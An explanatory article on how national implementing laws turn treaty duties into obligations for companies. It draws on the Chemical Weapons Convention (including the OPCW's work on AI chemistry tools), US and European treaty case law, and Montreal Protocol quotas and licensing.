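# National implementing laws that pass treaty duties on to private industry

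## How a treaty reaches a company

National implementing laws are the statutes and regulations that turn a state's treaty duties into duties for people and companies. States need them because a treaty generally binds only the states that have joined it, while much of the conduct that treaties aim to change is commercial. Companies make nearly all refrigerants, pesticides and machine tools, and they must follow the law of the country where they operate. A state that has agreed to end the use of a chemical must therefore get its own industry to stop using it.

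States have used national laws to bind private companies to treaty rules on ozone-depleting substances, toxic chemicals, weapons-related exports and genetically modified organisms. An agreement on the most capable AI models would also have to reach private companies, since they build most of those models.

### The chemical weapons body and the AI companies

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, runs the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1997. The Convention had 193 member states in November 2026, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*. The OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in March, presents the findings of a working group of the organisation's scientific advisers that studied AI's effects on chemistry during 2025. One of its subjects is retrosynthesis software, which works backwards from a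 desired molecule to the ingredients and steps needed to make it. Such software speeds up ordinary research, but it could also let a person with less training design a toxic chemical or work out how to make a known one.

The working group mentions that vendors of this software could check who a user is before opening the advanced functions, block attempts to design prohibited chemicals, and test a model for dangerous abilities before release. On vendors, though, it recommends only that OPCW staff keep an up-to-date list of them, "attempt to raise awareness" of the risks among them, and encourage good practice. It also recommends a list of warning signs of misuse that authorities in the member states could look out for.

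Sofi (2026) writes in an opinion article, *The World Has Arms Control Regimes*, that the OPCW cannot legally compel a private company in San Francisco to submit its model evaluations for outside review, or to disclose what its own staff found when they tried to draw harmful answers out of a model. The OPCW also cannot require the company to consult it before releasing a new version.

Sofi is right about the organisation's powers, although the Convention does reach people at AI companies. It forbids states to help anyone make chemical weapons and requires them to prohibit everyone on their territory from giving such help. An engineer who knowingly helped a customer make sarin would commit a crime in any member state that has passed the required law. But the Convention contains no duty to test, license or report on AI models, so member states have no such duties to pass on to companies.

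Only the member states could add such a duty, and they are at an early stage. India took note of the working group's recommendations and looked forward to consultations about them (*Statement by the Delegation of the Republic of India to the OPCW*, 2026). China offered cooperation at a workshop in Hangzhou in September 2026, where a vice minister spoke of developing shared AI tools for the prohibition of chemical weapons (eHangzhou, *China to promote intl cooperation in creating AI public goods*, 2026). Britain told the members' annual conference that November that AI may alter proliferation risks. Its *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (Department for Energy Security & Net Zero) says the OPCW can adapt when its members give it "the mandate and resources to do so", and looks to a review conference in 2028 for substantial reform of verification.

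Suppose the members agreed in 2028 that vendors of chemical AI tools must check their users' identity. In most countries, vendors would have no legal duty to do so until national law required it. Some constitutions make a treaty part of national law on ratification, but even there a court may find the text too vague to apply to a company.

### The chain from treaty to company

A treaty places a duty on the state, which then passes an implementing law. The law gives each company its own duty, such as to stop making a substance or to record how much of it the company makes. It also names a national authority, the government body that licenses companies, inspects them and collects their data. The state compiles the data from all its companies into a report and sends it to the treaty body, which is the meeting of parties, committee or secretariat that runs the treaty. Under the Chemical Weapons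 Convention, this report is called a declaration.

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs briefly describes one such chain. Chinese law penalizes people who illegally make, transport, stockpile or use toxic substances to endanger public safety. The government submits declarations to the OPCW, on time by its own account, and China had received 710 OPCW inspections by March 2025. The inspection figure is the most informative of these facts because it counts visits by outsiders, whereas a penalty can exist in law even if courts rarely impose it.

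A treaty duty can fail to reach a company before any legislature acts, because the state has not joined the treaty or the treaty does not cover the activity. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, does not cover AI models. A treaty's coverage can also shrink as technology changes. The OPCW working group points out that a customer may soon be able to design a molecule with software and have an automated laboratory elsewhere make it, without handling the ingredients. Monitoring based on purchases of chemicals and equipment would then be incomplete, even in a country that had fully implemented the treaty.

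The legislature may pass no law, or an incomplete one. A decree may name a national authority that has no staff or no right to demand documents. The authority may also lack a list of the companies it is supposed to supervise, and it cannot license a company it doesn't know about. The company may not know of its duty, may find the fine cheaper than compliance, or may move the work to a country with a weaker law. Its figures may be late or false. It may also have a legitimate reason to withhold some of them, because production data can reveal trade secrets.

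The next step is the state's report to the OPCW, which has described its own difficulties in handling these reports. Roughly 90 of its 193 members send declarations, but many members have little industry to declare, so the rest are not all in default. Nearly a third of the 90 use non-standard formats, some of them printed or handwritten. The documents arrive in six languages and run from half a page to more than 2,000 pages. Staff enter all of this by hand, which is slow and invites errors, and the secretariat lacks the structured data it would need to identify inconsistencies and trends. Even when the law is in force and a company has counted honestly, the secretariat cannot readily compare the company's figure with last year's.

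Even when a treaty body clearly sees that something is wrong at a company, it can complain only to the government. It cannot fine the company or take away its licence. OPCW inspectors do enter private plants, and the budget for 2027 provides for 241 inspections under Article VI, the part of the Convention that deals with peaceful chemical activity. But they can enter because the state has consented and its law obliges the owner to admit them. A correction has to follow the same route as the original duty, from the treaty body to the government, then to the legislature or the ministry, and then to the firm.

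### What the state owes, and how much choice it has

The general law of treaties governs the first step, from the treaty to the state. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which entered into force in January 1980, contains most of that law. Article 26 makes every treaty in force binding on its parties and requires them to perform it in good faith. Under Article 27, a party "may not invoke the provisions of its internal law as justification" for failing to perform a treaty.

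A government therefore cannot defend itself by arguing that its parliament voted the bill down, that its constitution leaves chemicals to the provinces, or that an older statute guarantees companies the secrecy of their production figures. Article 27 allows one narrow exception, set out in Article 46. A state may contest its consent to a treaty if the person who gave that consent plainly broke a fundamental national rule about who may conclude treaties. Because this exception concerns how the state came to be bound, it does not help a government that joined properly and then failed to legislate.

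Neither article binds a company. Article 27 does not repeal the older statute or give a national judge the power to impose a fine, and under general international law a private firm's conduct does not count as the state's own. A factory can therefore operate lawfully under national law while its activities put the country in breach of the treaty. Other states can protest to the government, but they have no claim against the factory under the treaty.

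A government's freedom to design its implementing law depends on the wording of the treaty duty. Some treaties prescribe the specific action a government must take, which lawyers call a duty of conduct. (Some use the term more loosely for a duty to make a serious effort.) For example, the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member to prohibit persons on its territory from doing what the treaty forbids states to do, and to back the ban with criminal penalties. A government that relied on a voluntary chemical industry code instead would be in breach, even if the code worked perfectly.

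A duty of result sets an outcome and lets each state choose how to reach it. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, limits how much of certain substances a country may produce and consume. *Planning, Designing and Implementing Policies to Control Ozone Depleting Substances* (2003), a United Nations Environment Programme handbook for developing countries, lists many ways to meet those limits, including bans, licences, import quotas, taxes, technical standards, labels, training and voluntary pledges by industry. It contains no template law because, in its view, countries differ too much in government, economy and culture for a single one to fit. This freedom has practical limits. According to the handbook, money spent on substitute technologies is likely to be wasted without a national policy framework, because companies will still have an economic reason to use the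 old substances.

Neither a duty of conduct nor a duty of result is clearly better for the other parties to a treaty. They can check a duty of conduct by reading a statute, but a government can pass the prescribed statute and change nothing. A duty of result is harder to satisfy merely by passing a law, but it requires something countable, such as tonnes of a substance, and honest figures. The other parties can see a shortfall only once the year's figures are available. A duty of result also means that a company with plants in ten countries may face ten different laws implementing one treaty.

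### What an implementing law can do to a company

An implementing law affects a company mostly through bans, licences, reporting duties and inspections. A ban may make it a crime for any firm to produce a nerve agent. A licence is a national authority's permission for one company to make, import, export or use something controlled. A refrigerant importer, for example, may need one before each shipment. Under a reporting duty, a chemical plant may have to tell the authority every year how many tonnes of a listed substance it made. The plant's owner may also have to show inspectors the production line and the records.

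A law can also use other instruments, such as taxes, but a tax changes what is profitable and leaves a company free to pay and carry on. The four direct duties also depend on one another. If a law contains a ban but no inspections, the authority will learn of breaches mainly by accident or from informers. Without inspections, it must also take companies' reports on trust. Licensing gives companies permission to operate, and the applications give the authority the list of companies it needs to know who should report and where to inspect.

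### Adoption, content and enforcement gaps

National implementation can fall short in three ways, which a hypothetical example can illustrate. In this example, three countries, Arden, Brome and Corvia, ratify the same treaty on a poisonous solvent. The treaty obliges each of them to ban unlicensed production, collect yearly figures from every producer and let inspectors into the plants.

Arden ratifies the treaty, but its implementing bill lapses when an election intervenes. This leaves an adoption gap, the lack of an implementing law, so a factory there makes 40 tonnes of the solvent a year without breaking any law.

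Brome passes a statute within a year that requires licences and sets heavy fines, but it defines a producer as a firm that makes the solvent for sale. A paint company that makes 40 tonnes and uses all of it in its own works therefore needs no licence and reports nothing. This is a content gap, in which the law leaves out something that the treaty requires. The drafters may have copied the definition from an old tax law without any bad faith.

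Corvia has an enforcement gap, meaning that its law is complete but nobody applies it. The ministry has assigned enforcement to two officials who have other jobs and have never visited a plant. A third factory openly makes its 40 tonnes without the licence the law requires, and faces no consequences.

An outsider could discover Arden's gap in an afternoon by searching for a statute. Finding Brome's would take a lawyer who compares the law with the treaty line by line and knows the trade well enough to ask about firms that consume their own product. Corvia's would not appear in the text of its law, so somebody would have to visit the factory or compare Corvia's figures with an independent source, such as sales of the raw material. The governments' reports would help little, because Arden might send none, Brome would send an honest total that is 40 tonnes too low, and Corvia would forward whatever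 its companies wrote.

Which government is in breach again depends on the treaty's wording. If the treaty had asked only for a law with certain contents, Corvia could claim to have performed it, though the other parties might answer that passing a law without enforcing it is not performance in good faith. If the treaty had instead capped each country's production at 50 tonnes and let each choose how to meet the cap, all three would be within the limit, including Arden, which has no law, at least until a second factory opened.

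The remedies also differ. Arden needs a new law, Brome needs an amendment, and Corvia needs money for inspectors. A country can also fix one gap and still have another. If Arden copied Brome's statute, one more country would have an implementing law, but Arden's factory could carry on as before if it used the solvent itself.

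## When a treaty binds companies without a new statute

In the example above, Arden's solvent factory broke no law because Arden ratified the treaty but did not pass its implementing bill. Whether a real factory would be liable in the same situation depends partly on the country's constitution. Some constitutions let courts apply a ratified treaty directly, without an implementing law. Even then, the factory would probably not be liable, because few treaties contain a rule that a court could use against a company.

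### Monism and dualism in real constitutions

Under monism, a treaty becomes part of national law once the state has ratified it and, in most monist countries, published it. Judges may then apply it much as they would a statute. Under dualism, a treaty has no force in national law until a statute gives it effect, and if a treaty and a statute conflict, judges must follow the statute.

A monist constitution makes a treaty part of national law, but judges still need a provision in the treaty that can decide the case before them. Lawyers call a provision self-executing if national courts can apply it without an implementing law. A treaty in which governments merely promise to legislate can be part of a monist country's law without containing any provision that its judges can apply.

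National rules differ widely on whether a treaty needs a statute to take effect in domestic law. Britain virtually always requires an act of Parliament, while Dutch law directly incorporates many treaties even without parliament's explicit approval, as Justice Stephen Breyer noted in his dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Medellin v. Texas* (2008).

Under Article 93 of the Dutch constitution, provisions of treaties and of decisions by international institutions become binding once the government has published them, if their content allows them to bind everyone. Article 94 bars courts from applying a statute that conflicts with such a provision.

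A Dutch case about smoking tested how precise a treaty provision must be for a court to apply it. The Netherlands had banned smoking in cafés but exempted small ones that the owner ran without staff. An anti-smoking association sued, relying on the World Health Organization's tobacco convention, which obliges each party to adopt effective measures against tobacco smoke in indoor public places. In 2014 the Dutch Supreme Court found the required result precise enough for a court to apply, and it struck out the exemption. The treaty thus gave owners of small cafés a new duty, but only by removing an exemption. The ban, the inspectors and the fines all came from Dutch legislation.

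Article 55 of the French constitution gives a treaty that France has ratified and published higher authority than statutes, provided that the other party applies it too. In 1975 the coffee importer Jacques Vabre used this rule to recover a tax on coffee extract from the Netherlands. France's highest civil court found that the tax conflicted with the treaty that founded the European Economic Community, and applied the treaty over a later customs statute. The company was using the treaty against the state, which is much easier than using it to put a new duty on a company. The French parliament votes before many ratifications because Article 53 requires an act of parliament for treaties that commit public money or change matters reserved to statute. That act normally only authorises ratification and does not create offences or inspectors.

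The standard British authority is the Tin Council case. The International Tin Council, a treaty organisation of 23 states and the European Community, bought and sold tin to stabilise the price. In 1985 it ran out of money, owing hundreds of millions of pounds to brokers and banks. The creditors sued the member states, arguing among other things that international law made them liable for the council's debts. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected the claims in 1989. The judges reasoned that the government makes treaties but only Parliament can change the law, so a treaty that Parliament has not enacted can neither give private parties rights nor take rights away. A British minister therefore could not impose a treaty duty on a company without a statute.

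China does not fit neatly into either family. Its constitution provides for the ratification of treaties but contains no general rule on their force in court. Individual statutes fill part of the gap. The Civil Procedure Law, for instance, requires courts to apply a treaty where it differs from the law's own provisions. China's general civil statute used to contain a similar clause, but the Civil Code that replaced it in 2021 does not. Chinese courts apply the United Nations convention on international sales contracts directly to disputes between companies. They treat the agreements of the World Trade Organization differently. Under rules that the Supreme People's Court issued in 2002, judges must decide cases under Chinese legislation and may use the agreements only to choose between possible readings of it. Whether a treaty binds Chinese companies therefore depends on the field.

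### The American doctrine from Foster to Medellín

The American constitution looks monist because its Supremacy Clause makes treaties "the supreme Law of the Land", alongside the constitution and federal statutes, and binds state judges to them. In *Ware v. Hylton* (1796), the Supreme Court used the peace treaty with Britain to override a Virginia law that had let debtors discharge their British debts by paying the state. According to the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, this was the first ruling to state the principle that a treaty overrides contrary state or local law.

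The U.S. Supreme Court qualified that principle in *Foster v. Neilson* (1829). The plaintiffs had bought roughly 2,500 acres in a district that both Spain and the United States had claimed. Their title went back to a Spanish grant of 1804, and Congress had declared such grants void. But in a treaty of 1819, the two countries had agreed that earlier Spanish grants "shall be ratified and confirmed".

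Chief Justice John Marshall read the treaty's words as a promise that Congress would confirm the grants later. If the treaty had confirmed them itself, he reasoned, it would have repealed the contrary acts of Congress. Until Congress confirmed the grants, the court had to follow the existing statutes, so the plaintiffs lost. His test, which American courts still use, separates a treaty that "operates of itself" from one in which a party promises to do something. Judges treat the first kind like a statute, but the legislature must carry out the second kind before a court can apply it.

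The result of this test can depend on how a verb is translated. Four years later, in *United States v. Percheman*, the court looked at the Spanish text of the same clause for the first time. It read that text as confirming the grants by force of the treaty itself, and reversed its earlier view.

American courts applied many treaties directly. *International Law at a Crossroads* finds that, from the country's founding to the early twentieth century, they consistently presumed a treaty to be self-executing if it created a private right. The Supreme Court's cases concerned contracts, property and inheritance, detention, or the right to carry on a trade. In *Asakura v. City of Seattle* (1924), a Japanese pawnbroker used a treaty with Japan to defeat a city ordinance that reserved pawnbrokers' licences for citizens. The rights in these cases all protected private parties and did not require companies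 to apply for licences or open their books to inspectors.

*Medellín* also began with a private right. José Medellín, a Mexican citizen whom Texas had sentenced to death for murder, asked for a review of his case because the police had not told him that he could contact his consulate. The International Court of Justice had ruled in 2004 that the United States owed such a review to him and 50 other Mexicans, and President George W. Bush had then issued a memorandum directing state courts to comply. The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that neither the international judgment nor the memorandum was federal law that a Texas court had to obey.

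Everyone agreed that the United States had a duty under international law to comply with the international court's judgment. But Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, noted that each member of the United Nations only "undertakes to comply" with the court's decisions. He read this as a promise of future action by governments and legislatures. The United Nations Charter's only remedy for a breach is a complaint to the Security Council, where the United States has a veto. Roberts thought this veto would mean nothing if American courts had to enforce the judgment anyway. The majority also found no country that treated such judgments as binding in its own courts.

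In its ruling on the memorandum, the majority held that a president cannot turn a treaty that is not self-executing into domestic law on his own, because making law requires Congress. An administration that has ratified such a treaty on a chemical, for example, therefore cannot impose the treaty's terms on manufacturers by decree unless a statute already gives it the power to do so.

Critics have mostly attacked how the majority looked for self-execution. Geslison (2009) reads the decision as creating a presumption that treaties are not self-executing, and reports the complaint that justices who claim to follow the founders' understanding had abandoned it. The majority denied that it required particular wording, but Breyer objected that it was looking for language that treaties hardly ever contain. He listed 29 cases in which the Supreme Court had held or assumed that a treaty provision was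 self-executing, and two in which it had reached the opposite conclusion, one of which it later reversed. He argued that because countries have different constitutional rules, negotiators have no reason to specify what one country's judges should do. He would have considered instead whether a provision deals with ordinary private rights, whether its standards are definite enough for a judge to apply, and whether applying it would mean creating a new kind of lawsuit.

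Vázquez (2008), in *Treaties as Law of the Land*, argues that under the Supremacy Clause, judges should enforce a treaty wherever they would enforce a statute with the same content, unless the treaty makers have clearly stated that it needs legislation. The Senate can make such a statement when it approves the treaty, so the political branches lose no control. Vázquez would limit *Medellín* to duties that call for choices judges should not make, since the international judgment in that case had left the United States to arrange the reviews "by means of its own choosing".

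Sloss (2012) proposes first working out what the treaty requires of the country, then using domestic law to decide who must carry it out. Vázquez (2012) agrees that it is a mistake to look in the treaty for who must carry it out, since treaties almost always leave that to national law.

Defenders of the ruling, in the Federalist Society's *Medellin v. Texas, Part I*, rely on the treaties' wording and diplomatic remedies, on more than four decades of consistent American policy, and on the fact that no other country enforces these judgments in its courts. The last point is poor evidence of what the treaty meant, because a British court would refuse to enforce the judgment whatever the treaty meant. I think the case law supports the critics' argument about silence, but that argument did not help Medellín. Texas executed him in August 2008, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's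 *International Law Experts Question Supreme Court Decision in Medellin Case*.

### Why duties on companies still need a statute

Even if every American judge adopted Vázquez's view tomorrow, most regulatory treaties would still need an implementing law. The same is true in the Netherlands and France. The argument has three premises:

1. A court can punish a company only under a law that defines the offence and the penalty.
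2. A national authority has only the powers and the money that the legislature gives it.
3. Treaties usually place their duties on states and leave open what each company must do.

If all three hold, a ratified treaty cannot by itself license, inspect or fine anyone. Each has exceptions, however.

The firmest premise is that courts need a statute to punish. Since 1812 American federal courts have refused to punish conduct that Congress has not made a crime, and the French constitution requires statutes to define serious offences and their penalties. Vázquez accepts that a treaty may need legislation because it attempts something only a statute can do. A treaty ban on a solvent would also normally set no fines, so a judge applying it would have no sentence to impose.

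But a company can owe compensation without committing an offence. The Warsaw Convention of 1929 makes airlines liable for injuries to passengers on international flights, and American courts have applied it without an implementing law. In *Olympic Airways v. Husain* (2004), one of Breyer's examples, a passenger with asthma died after a flight attendant refused to move him away from the smokers, and his widow won damages from the airline. The treaty set the standard for liability, and she enforced it by suing in an existing court. Private lawsuits work much less well for a solvent that slightly raises the risk of cancer for millions of people, because few of them will know that it has harmed them and fewer will sue.

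A country needs no new statute to implement a treaty if an authority already has the necessary powers and money. For example, a ministry with a general power to license imports of dangerous chemicals can add another chemical to its list by regulation. The ministry still depends on the existing statute that gave it this power. Without such a statute, it has no right to enter a factory. In the United States, it would also have no budget for the work, because the Constitution forbids spending that Congress has not approved.

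Some treaties are worded in a way that clearly calls for further legislation. In a plant protection treaty of 1951 that Justice John Paul Stevens quoted in *Medellín*, governments "undertake to adopt the legislative, technical and administrative measures" it specifies. A national cap causes a different problem because it does not set limits for individual companies. If a treaty limits a country to 50 tonnes of a solvent and two factories each make 40, the country has exceeded its limit by 30 tonnes, but no judge can work out from the treaty which factory must cut back. Somebody has to divide the national limit into company quotas, which is a political choice.

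Some courts are still willing to apply a treaty provision directly when its wording mentions only states. France's highest administrative court held in 2012 that such a provision can have direct effect if it does not solely govern relations between states and needs no further act to affect individuals. The Dutch judges in the smoking case went further and applied a clause that obliged governments to adopt measures.

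Negotiators can also word a treaty so that national courts can apply it directly. The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea makes decisions of its Seabed Disputes Chamber, which can hear disputes with private mining contractors, enforceable in member countries like judgments of their own highest courts. European Union regulations likewise bind companies directly, because the member states gave them that force in the EU's founding treaties. In a dualist country, even a treaty worded this way needs a statute to take effect in domestic law.

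A treaty can bind a company without a new statute when a private party sues under it, when it removes an exemption from an existing law, or when an authority already has the power to act. None of these applied in Arden, so its factory would remain free to make the solvent even if the country had copied the Dutch constitution.

### When a treaty body changes the limits

Many regulatory treaties allow the parties to adjust limits or grant exemptions at their meetings. Even in a country with a good implementing law, it may be unclear whether these later changes bind companies. The leading American case is *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), in which the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered a dispute under the Montreal Protocol.

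The dispute concerned methyl bromide, a pesticide that growers inject into soil before planting and that damages the ozone layer. Developed countries had to stop producing and consuming it by 2005, except for uses that the parties agreed were critical. In March 2004 the parties allowed the United States 8,942 tonnes for 16 categories of critical use. New production and imports could supply 7,659 tonnes, and the other 1,283 had to come from existing stocks. The parties' decisions required each country to take account of available stocks and to permit new production only after it had taken all feasible steps to reduce the need.

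The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then authorised the full 7,659 tonnes. It did not publish the size of the national stockpile, although the evidence suggested that it was at least as large as the whole critical-use allocation for 2005. The EPA also let users without a critical need draw on the stocks. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued, arguing that the rule violated the parties' decisions.

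The group first had to show that the rule harmed its members enough to give them a right to sue. The EPA estimated a person's lifetime risk of non-fatal skin cancer from the rule at one in 129,000, while a methyl bromide industry group that had joined the case estimated it at one in 200,000. The judges calculated that two to four of the suing group's nearly half a million members would get skin cancer as a result, and let the case proceed.

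The group lost on the main question. Judge Raymond Randolph held that the parties' decisions were not law within the meaning of the Clean Air Act, the statute that implements the protocol in the United States, and that federal courts could not enforce them. He reasoned that treating them as law would raise serious constitutional problems, because Congress would have either handed lawmaking to an international meeting or allowed changes to a treaty without the Senate's approval. He compared the case to a treaty on saving fuel whose parties later agree on a speed limit of 45 miles per hour. In his view, nobody would think that agreement had changed the law on American highways.

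Randolph avoided the constitutional problem by reading the protocol as a political commitment that the parties enforce by negotiation. He noted that they had approved American exemptions for 2006 without complaining about the 2005 rule. Their silence is weak evidence, since governments often keep quiet about a breach for non-legal reasons. *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, questioned whether the parties' decisions are only political commitments. A decision could well bind the United States internationally and still be unenforceable in its courts, as the judgment at issue in *Medellín* later was.

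The holding is narrower than the rhetoric about lawmaking suggests. Judge Harry Edwards, concurring, stressed that the parties' decisions filled gaps in the treaty rather than interpreting unclear terms. He left open how a court should treat an international tribunal's interpretation. The ruling also does not prevent the EPA from choosing to follow the parties' decisions within the limits of its statute.

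The statute's definition of the Montreal Protocol includes "adjustments", the formal changes to the phase-out schedules that the parties can adopt without ratification. Both sides agreed that the decisions on critical uses were not adjustments. But when Congress amended the statute to cover the methyl bromide phase-out, it tied the schedule to the protocol as it stood on 21 October 1998 and forbade the EPA to be stricter. A later, faster schedule would therefore not have applied to American producers under that clause. The D.C. Circuit did not decide whether including adjustments in the definition raises the same constitutional problem.

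If a treaty's limits change at meetings, the implementing law has to provide for the changes. It can refer to the treaty as the parties update it, which is quick but may conflict with a constitution that reserves lawmaking to the legislature. It can refer to the treaty's text as of a certain date, which is safe but leaves companies under old limits until the legislature acts again. Or it can empower a national authority to adopt each new limit by regulation, so that the duty comes from a national body. Stevens mentioned another option in *Medellín*, a waiting period. Under an American fisheries statute, international agreements took effect only after 120 days, which gave politicians time to object.

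Article 93 of the Dutch Constitution expressly covers decisions of international institutions, so a decision precise enough to bind everyone can enter Dutch law on publication. A decision adopted at a treaty meeting might therefore bind a pesticide maker in Rotterdam but not one in Texas, though the Dutch maker would face a fine only if a Dutch statute provided for one.

### How far a federal implementing law may reach

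In a federation, the national legislature may also lack the power to pass the law that a treaty requires. In the United States, a case about migratory birds settled most of this question. Congress had passed a statute to protect the birds in 1913, but two federal trial courts struck it down because the constitution left the regulation of game to the states. The government then concluded a treaty with Britain, acting for Canada, and Congress passed a new statute in 1918 to implement the treaty. Missouri sued to stop Ray Holland, a federal game warden, from enforcing the new statute.

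In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), the Supreme Court upheld the statute. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes reasoned that if the treaty was valid, Congress could pass whatever law was necessary and proper to carry it out, even on a subject it might not otherwise control. Critics have worried ever since that a president and a willing Senate could enlarge the federal government's powers by making treaties.

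The court had a chance to revisit the point in *Bond v. United States* (2014). Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, had spread irritant chemicals on the car door, mailbox and doorknob of a woman who was pregnant by Bond's husband. The woman suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the statute that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, and she received a six-year prison sentence.

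All nine justices voted to overturn the conviction. Six did so without reconsidering *Missouri v. Holland*. They held that courts should not apply an implementing law to an ordinary local crime unless Congress has clearly said it applies, and found that Congress had not. Justices Antonin Scalia, Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito thought that the statute plainly covered Bond's conduct but that Congress had no power to reach it. Holmes's rule therefore survives, but prosecutors can no longer assume that a statute applies to everything its words literally describe.

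The US Congress can regulate manufacturing and trade across state lines under its ordinary power over commerce, so it seldom needs a treaty to justify laws on industry. Canada's Parliament has less power to implement treaties. In 1937 the Privy Council in London, then Canada's highest court of appeal, struck down federal labour laws that implemented international conventions, because working conditions were a provincial matter and signing a treaty did not change that. The Canadian government can still ratify a treaty on such a subject, but it depends on each province to pass the law that binds employers there.

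## Production caps and trade licences under the Montreal Protocol

Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, national caps fall in stages, and each government chooses how to divide its caps among companies. According to the treaty's Ozone Secretariat, the 198 parties have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 extended the limits to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), the refrigerants that replaced many of the older chemicals. HFCs do not damage the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases.

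### From a national cap to company quotas

In the protocol, "consumption" does not mean the amount that people use. UNEP's *ODS import/export licensing systems resource module* (1999), a manual for officials in developing countries, defines it as a sum:

*Consumption = production + imports − exports*

A government can compile production, import and export figures from factory and customs records, without surveying the people who use the chemicals. The production figure excludes any amount that a company destroys by an approved method or converts entirely into other chemicals.

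Because some substances do more damage than others, the treaty multiplies each quantity by the substance's ozone-depleting potential (ODP). This number compares the harm from one kilogram with the harm from a kilogram of CFC-11, an early refrigerant and foam-blowing gas. CFC-12, once the standard gas in car air conditioners, has an ODP of 1, CFC-113 has 0.8 and CFC-115 has 0.6. A country adds up the results for each group of substances:

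*Calculated level = sum of (tonnes of each substance × its ODP)*

For HFCs the weight is global warming potential, which compares a gas with carbon dioxide.

Suppose a country has two CFC producers, Ashby and Brook, and one importer, Crane. In the reference year, production came to 1,000 ODP tonnes. Imports added 120 and exports took away 120, so consumption was also 1,000. The treaty now requires the country to halve both figures, which is the cut that the 1987 text planned for CFCs by the late 1990s. The national authority gives each company half of what it had before:

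| Company | Reference year | Production quota (ODP tonnes) | Consumption quota (ODP tonnes) | What the company may now do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashby | Made 600 tonnes of CFC-12 and exported 120 | 300 | 240 | Make 300 tonnes of CFC-12, if it exports 60 |
| Brook | Made 500 tonnes of CFC-113 | 200 | 200 | Make 250 tonnes of CFC-113 |
| Crane | Imported 200 tonnes of CFC-115 | 0 | 60 | Import 100 tonnes of CFC-115 |

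A company needs a production quota for everything it makes and a consumption quota for everything it supplies to the home market. The country produces 500 ODP tonnes, imports 60 and exports 60, so its consumption is 500. Crane, an importer, could switch to CFC-12, but it could then import only 60 tonnes because CFC-12 does more damage to the ozone layer than the gas it imports now. If the law allows trading, Crane could instead sell its consumption quota to Ashby, a producer, which could then sell its whole output at home. National consumption would stay at 500 ODP tonnes in either case.

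The authority could have divided the cap differently. Quotas based on past sales are easy to calculate and please established companies, but they give the most to the companies that sold the most of a harmful product and nothing to new importers. Singapore, which imported all its CFCs, auctioned about half of its quotas instead. Officials at a November 2025 meeting still listed new importers and unused quotas among their difficulties, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Outcomes of the informal meeting on facilitating implementation of the Montreal Protocol* (2025).

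The formula also gives companies a reason to misreport trade. If Ashby claims to have exported 60 tonnes but sells them at home, the country will report consumption of 500 when the true figure is 560. Smuggling 60 tonnes into the country causes the same error. An inspector at Ashby's factory would find nothing wrong in either case, since the company made only what its quota allowed.

### The illegal CFC trade and Article 4B

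The original protocol did not require trade licences. Developed countries had to stop producing and importing new CFCs by the start of 1996, with small exceptions, but developing countries had until 2010. Meanwhile, millions of American and European cars still had air conditioners that ran on CFC-12. A smuggler could buy the gas cheaply where factories still made it legally and sell it where it had become scarce.

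The illegal trade emerged in the mid-1990s, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *Briefing to the Informal Meeting on Facilitating Implementation of the Montreal Protocol* (2025). The agency is a campaigning group that investigates environmental crime. It cites an estimate that this trade had reached 10 to 20 per cent of the legal trade by the time the parties ordered a study of it in 2005. Smugglers hid cylinders, put false labels on them, or declared a cargo to be in transit and then sold it locally. Used CFCs did not count towards a country's cap, so some traders passed off new CFCs as recycled.

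In 1997 the parties added Article 4B, which requires each of them to license imports and exports of controlled substances, whether new, used, recycled or reclaimed. A trader therefore needs a licence even for gas that he calls recycled. The Ozone Secretariat's *Licensing systems (Article 4B, paragraph 4, of the Montreal Protocol)* (2006) gives the deadline as 1 January 2000 or three months after the article took effect for the country concerned. Within three months of introducing its system, a government must report to the secretariat that the system exists and operates.

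Crane's quota limits its imports over a year, while a licence gives customs officers a document to compare with the cargo. UNEP OzonAction, the UN programme that helps developing countries comply, accepts that licensing alone cannot eliminate smuggling and considers it more effective when combined with quotas. It also runs a voluntary scheme that lets an authority ask the importing country, before licensing an export, whether the buyer has permission to receive the goods.

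In 2008, the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XX/14* recorded that 159 parties to the 1997 amendment had licensing systems, as did 18 countries that had not yet ratified it. All parties have since ratified the amendment, according to UNEP's *Policy licensing and quotas*.

### Trade limits, money and supervision

Article 4 of the protocol restricts trade with countries outside the treaty. For CFCs, the parties banned imports from non-parties in 1990 and exports to them in 1993. An export to a non-party no longer reduces a country's consumption. If Ashby shipped its 60 tonnes to a non-party, its country would have to report 560 tonnes and exceed its cap.

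A similar ban on HFC trade with countries outside the Kigali Amendment begins in 2033. By November 2026, 176 of the 198 parties had ratified the amendment, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*, so the other 22 have a few years to ratify before they lose access to most suppliers. The ban puts pressure only on countries that have not joined, because a country that has ratified can trade as freely with a weak licensing law as with a strong one.

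The Multilateral Fund, which the parties created in 1990, pays developing countries' agreed extra costs of complying, such as converting a refrigerator factory or training customs officers. It also helps pay for national ozone units, the small government offices that usually draft the rules, propose quotas and collect companies' figures. UNEP calls these units the key drivers of national policy. By October 2026 the fund had approved first-stage HFC plans worth $174.5 million for 91 countries, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). The same briefing reports that almost all parties had met their initial HFC targets.

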